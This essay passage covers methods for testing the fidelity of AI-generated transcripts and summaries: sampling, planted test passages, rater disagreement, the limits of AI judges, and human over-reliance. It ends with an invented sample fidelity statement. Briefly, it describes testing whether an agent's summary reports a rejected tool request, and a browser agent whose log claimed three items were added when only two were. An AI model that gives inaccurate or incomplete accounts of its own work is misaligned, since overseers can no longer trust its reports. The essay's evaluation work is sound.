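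These figures hold only if each passage is an independent draw from a large collection, but passages from one interview share a speaker, a microphone and a room. A tester therefore learns much less from 300 passages from three interviews than from 300 passages from 100 interviews. Fox and colleagues allowed for this by treating whole consultations as the unit when they calculated their intervals. For the share of suspected errors that their reviewers upheld, this widened the interval from 9.7–11.3% to 8.9–12.1%.

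### The passage that matters

A low overall failure rate can hide a much higher rate for one group of people. Suppose a test covers 900 passages from native speakers, of which 9 fail, and 100 from people speaking a second language, of which 21 fail. The overall failure rate is 3%, but it is 1% for native speakers and 21% for second-language speakers. Testers should report the rate for each group separately whenever they have enough passages.

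A random sample can also miss an error in a single sentence, just as a low word error rate would hide the mistake in *Smith*. If one of an interview's 600 passages is wrong, a random sample of 100 passages will miss it five times out of six, and a sample of 299 will miss it about half the time.

No practical sample size solves this. A judge has to know what one person said in one passage, and an error rate only describes what to expect from a method across many. Anyone deciding a dispute about a passage should therefore go to the source, whatever the test results. They should start listening a little before the passage and stop a little after it, so that they hear the question and any correction.

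This rule depends on someone raising a dispute. A defendant who never hears the recording may not know that the transcript is wrong, so the top grade also requires checking every passage that bears on the decision.

### Planted passages

Real records may contain few examples of the cases a tester most wants to examine, such as a confession that the speaker immediately takes back. She can have actors record scripted passages with known hedges, corrections and quiet replies, using the same microphones and background noise as the real interviews. She then processes the recording with the software and settings used for those interviews and counts how many of the planted features the resulting record preserves. To test summaries of an agent's work, she can set up a tool that rejects the agent's first request and check whether the summary mentions the rejection. She should keep all of this staged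 material out of real records.

Natural slips of the tongue are also worth including, because planting only fluent sentences would not reveal whether a recognizer silently corrects speakers' errors. *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors (2025)* tested WhisperX, a recognizer based on Whisper, on recorded slips. When speakers said a wrong word, WhisperX kept that word in 31% of cases, silently corrected it in 43% and wrote something else wrong in 26%.

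Planted passages can be easier to record accurately than real speech. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, 18% of notes on scenarios written to contain traps had a confirmed failure, compared with 43% of notes on recorded UK consultations with actors as patients. A good result on planted passages therefore can't replace testing a sample of real ones.

Testers can also plant errors in a copy of a finished record to test how well reviewers catch them. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation (2026)* gives sensible rules for this. Each sentence gets at most one error, and the result must be plausible and read naturally. The error must also change the meaning, so replacing "multiple" with "several" doesn't count. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans (2026)*, which put errors into AI-written plans, also kept each plan consistent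 with the draft that went with it. Otherwise, a reviewer could spot an error by noticing a contradiction, without checking the source.

Removing a fact from a record is difficult. Fox and colleagues found that about a third of the facts in clinical notes were repeated within the same note. Only 71 of their 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed their checks. The rest failed mostly because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

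*RadMatch (2026)* shows that planted errors can work well as a test. Four radiologists read AI-style reports without knowing how many errors each contained. They recorded an average of 0.1 errors per reading when there were none and 4.2 when there were five to seven. But they judged 71% of the invented findings they recorded insignificant, although the researchers had meant every planted error to be significant. Someone other than the person who planted an error should therefore decide how much it matters.

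Some police departments already use a crude version of this test. Draft One can insert a nonsensical sentence that the officer has to find and delete before filing a report. According to Westword, a Denver newspaper, police in Frederick and Wheat Ridge, Colorado, use the option, while those in Arvada and Westminster have switched it off. The option is better than no check, but it shows only that an officer read the page. An officer who deletes the inserted sentence could still miss the change from "Do I" to "But I".

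### When raters disagree

Two careful reviewers often find different faults in the same text. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting (2025)*, three radiologists reviewed AI-generated reports, and one of them made 80% of the 369 corrections. A failure rate measured by a single rater may depend more on the rater than on the software.

The instructions matter even more. Fox and colleagues had an AI model review the same 1,295 suspected errors twice. The model upheld 9.3% of them when told to reject each one if it could defend the note at all, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with at least one upheld error rose from 28% to 97%.

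Reviewers given a strict instruction also dismiss some kinds of error more often than others. The audit's strict panel upheld 32% of suspected errors in doses and measurements, but only 4.5% of suspected cases where a note had turned a plan or possibility into something done or definite. A reviewer can nearly always find some defence for a missing "may", whereas a wrong number is easy to prove. A tester who wants to measure changes in certainty should therefore write a separate instruction for these changes, with examples, and print it beside the result. The tester should also report how often the two raters agreed and have a third person settle their disagreements.

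The batch should include some passages that nobody suspects of being wrong. In the audit, an independent clinician was given 16 suspected errors and judged all of them to be real, including four that the panel had rejected. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may have been real, or that clinicians may tend to accept whatever someone has flagged. Including passages that nobody suspects would help to distinguish these explanations.

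AI judges are cheaper but may share the recorder's faults, most obviously when the same model writes and checks a summary. They are also poor at detecting omissions, which matters a great deal here. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs for an AI judge on pairs of notes, one correct and one with a planted error. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error added or changed something and 0.50 to 0.63 when it left something out. Fox and colleagues ran the judges without extended reasoning to match the cost of everyday use.

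AI judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 25% of the notes with an omission and 3% of the correct ones, and another flagged 37% and 6%. An AI judge can help a person decide where to look, but because both versions missed most of the omissions, the lack of a flag is poor evidence that a record is complete.

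### What people miss when they check AI drafts

Many organizations rely on a person to approve each draft, but this check can fail badly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

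The figures don't carry over directly to transcripts, because the task was reading images and the suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases after a run of 10 correct ones. According to the review, it is plausible that fluent text makes people trust AI even more, but the review found no study that tested this directly.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment on a task closer to record-checking. They showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was right. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules for what counted as a valid figure.

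A dropped hedge probably resembles the last kind, because the sentence looks normal and the reader has to think about what it claims. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. Participants also rejected fewer figures when they had to supply the correct one, which suggests organizations should let reviewers flag a doubtful passage without having to fix it.

Better displays may speed up checking without making it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In one case, a participant believed the log when it showed that the agent had added three items to a restaurant order, but the order contained only two. A new interface helped people find errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and those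 who missed an error felt more confident than before. A study of 12 people could easily miss a modest improvement in accuracy.

Human review can still be useful. *For the Record*, a review of dictation tools in dentistry and wider healthcare (unrelated to the police-interview project of the same name), cites a study in which human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks (2025)* found nine studies with evidence that people over-rely on AI and four without. The evidence of over-reliance was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* also notes that over-reliance seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable.

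Naming a responsible person may therefore help, but a signature alone is weak evidence of a careful check. For important passages, the reviewer should listen to the source and write down its claims before reading the draft. None of these studies tested that order on transcripts, but it would keep the draft from influencing what the reviewer hears.

The reviewer also shouldn't be the only tester. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports on a two-month pilot in 2024 in which an AI scribe helped write 7,545 notes and physicians evaluated 356 of them for errors. Physicians who rate their own notes have the advantage of knowing what happened in the room, but they can fill in a missing fact from memory without noticing that the note omits it.

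### The time it takes

If each comparison takes a rater three minutes, two raters need a combined 10 hours for 100 passages and about 30 hours for 299. Preparing the passages takes even longer. No organization will do this for every interview, but one test can cover all the records that the same software makes with the same settings from similar material.

Even ordinary review can use up the time that AI saves. In simulations cited by *For the Record*, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial because it did not save as much time as they had hoped. Their deputy chief told a local broadcaster that reviewing the reports had cut into the time saved, according to EFF.

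Small organizations can't run such tests alone. According to the Federation of American Scientists, about three quarters of U.S. law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers, so they employ very few technical staff. A state agency or university could test each product for all of them and publish the passages it used. Each department would then only have to check a few of its own records and anything in dispute.

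A test is out of date once the software changes, and users may not find out about the change. Fox and colleagues audited three scribe products, none of which provided a version number. Running a fixed set of 30 planted passages every month would reveal a large change with little effort, but not a small one, since 30 passages without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%.

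### A completed fidelity statement

The statement below shows how all this might fit on one page. The record is invented and concerns a warehouse fire. It has to meet the highest grade because an insurer disputes the claim.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | Two-page summary of an interview with the tenant, November 12, 2026 |
| Use | Evidence for a contested decision: whether the insurer must pay |
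| Source | Audio, 42 minutes; hash 3fa2..., with an outside timestamp from the same day. The investigator's office keeps it until the claim and any appeal end. Both sides may listen to it. |
| Versions | 1. Audio. 2. AI transcript. 3. Transcript corrected against the whole recording. 4. AI summary of version 3. 5. Corrected summary (this record). |
| Method | Speech recognizer and language model, with versions, settings and prompts attached. Verbatim setting; no list of expected names. |
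| Left out | Fillers and pauses under two seconds, all of which remain in version 3; the tenant's account of his lease (31:10 to 36:45) |
| Certainty | Direct quotation of all nine hedged statements about the alarm, the charger and the door |
| Corrections | Two kept. At 12:41, asked who turned off the alarm: "I switched it off, no, it was already off." |
| Gaps and recorder's words | Four seconds inaudible at 18:22. At 27:05, "[charger?]" is the transcriber's guess. |
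| Links | All 34 claims link to a time in the recording |
| Test of the AI transcript and summary | 100 random passages from 100 other interviews: meaning changed in 6 (6%; 95% interval 2% to 13%). Planted passages: 27 of 30 survived. The software lost two hedges and one correction. |
| Check of this record | A. Osei compared all 71 passages about the fire with the audio and corrected four |
| Disputed passages | Both sides listened to 12:41 and 27:05 on November 20. They agree on the words at 12:41 but not at 27:05. |
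| Not tested | Whether the tenant told the truth; anything said before the recorder started |
| Person answerable | A. Osei, investigator, who listened to the whole recording; signed November 24, 2026 |

The 6% applies to the software's unedited output, so it explains why Osei had to check the summary but doesn't measure the corrected version's accuracy. The row listing what wasn't tested serves the same purpose as the assumptions in a licensing statement about a model's reasoning. A search aid would need only the rows on the source, method, links and test, and a warning that searches may miss relevant passages.

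Someone can still fill in the form carelessly, but most of its entries give an opponent something specific to check, such as a hash, a time in the recording or the 100 sampled passages, which the tester should keep. The insurer's lawyer can ask the tenant why he first said he had switched off the alarm. But she can't use the word at 27:05 to prove he mentioned a charger, because two sides have listened to the recording and still disagree about what he said.
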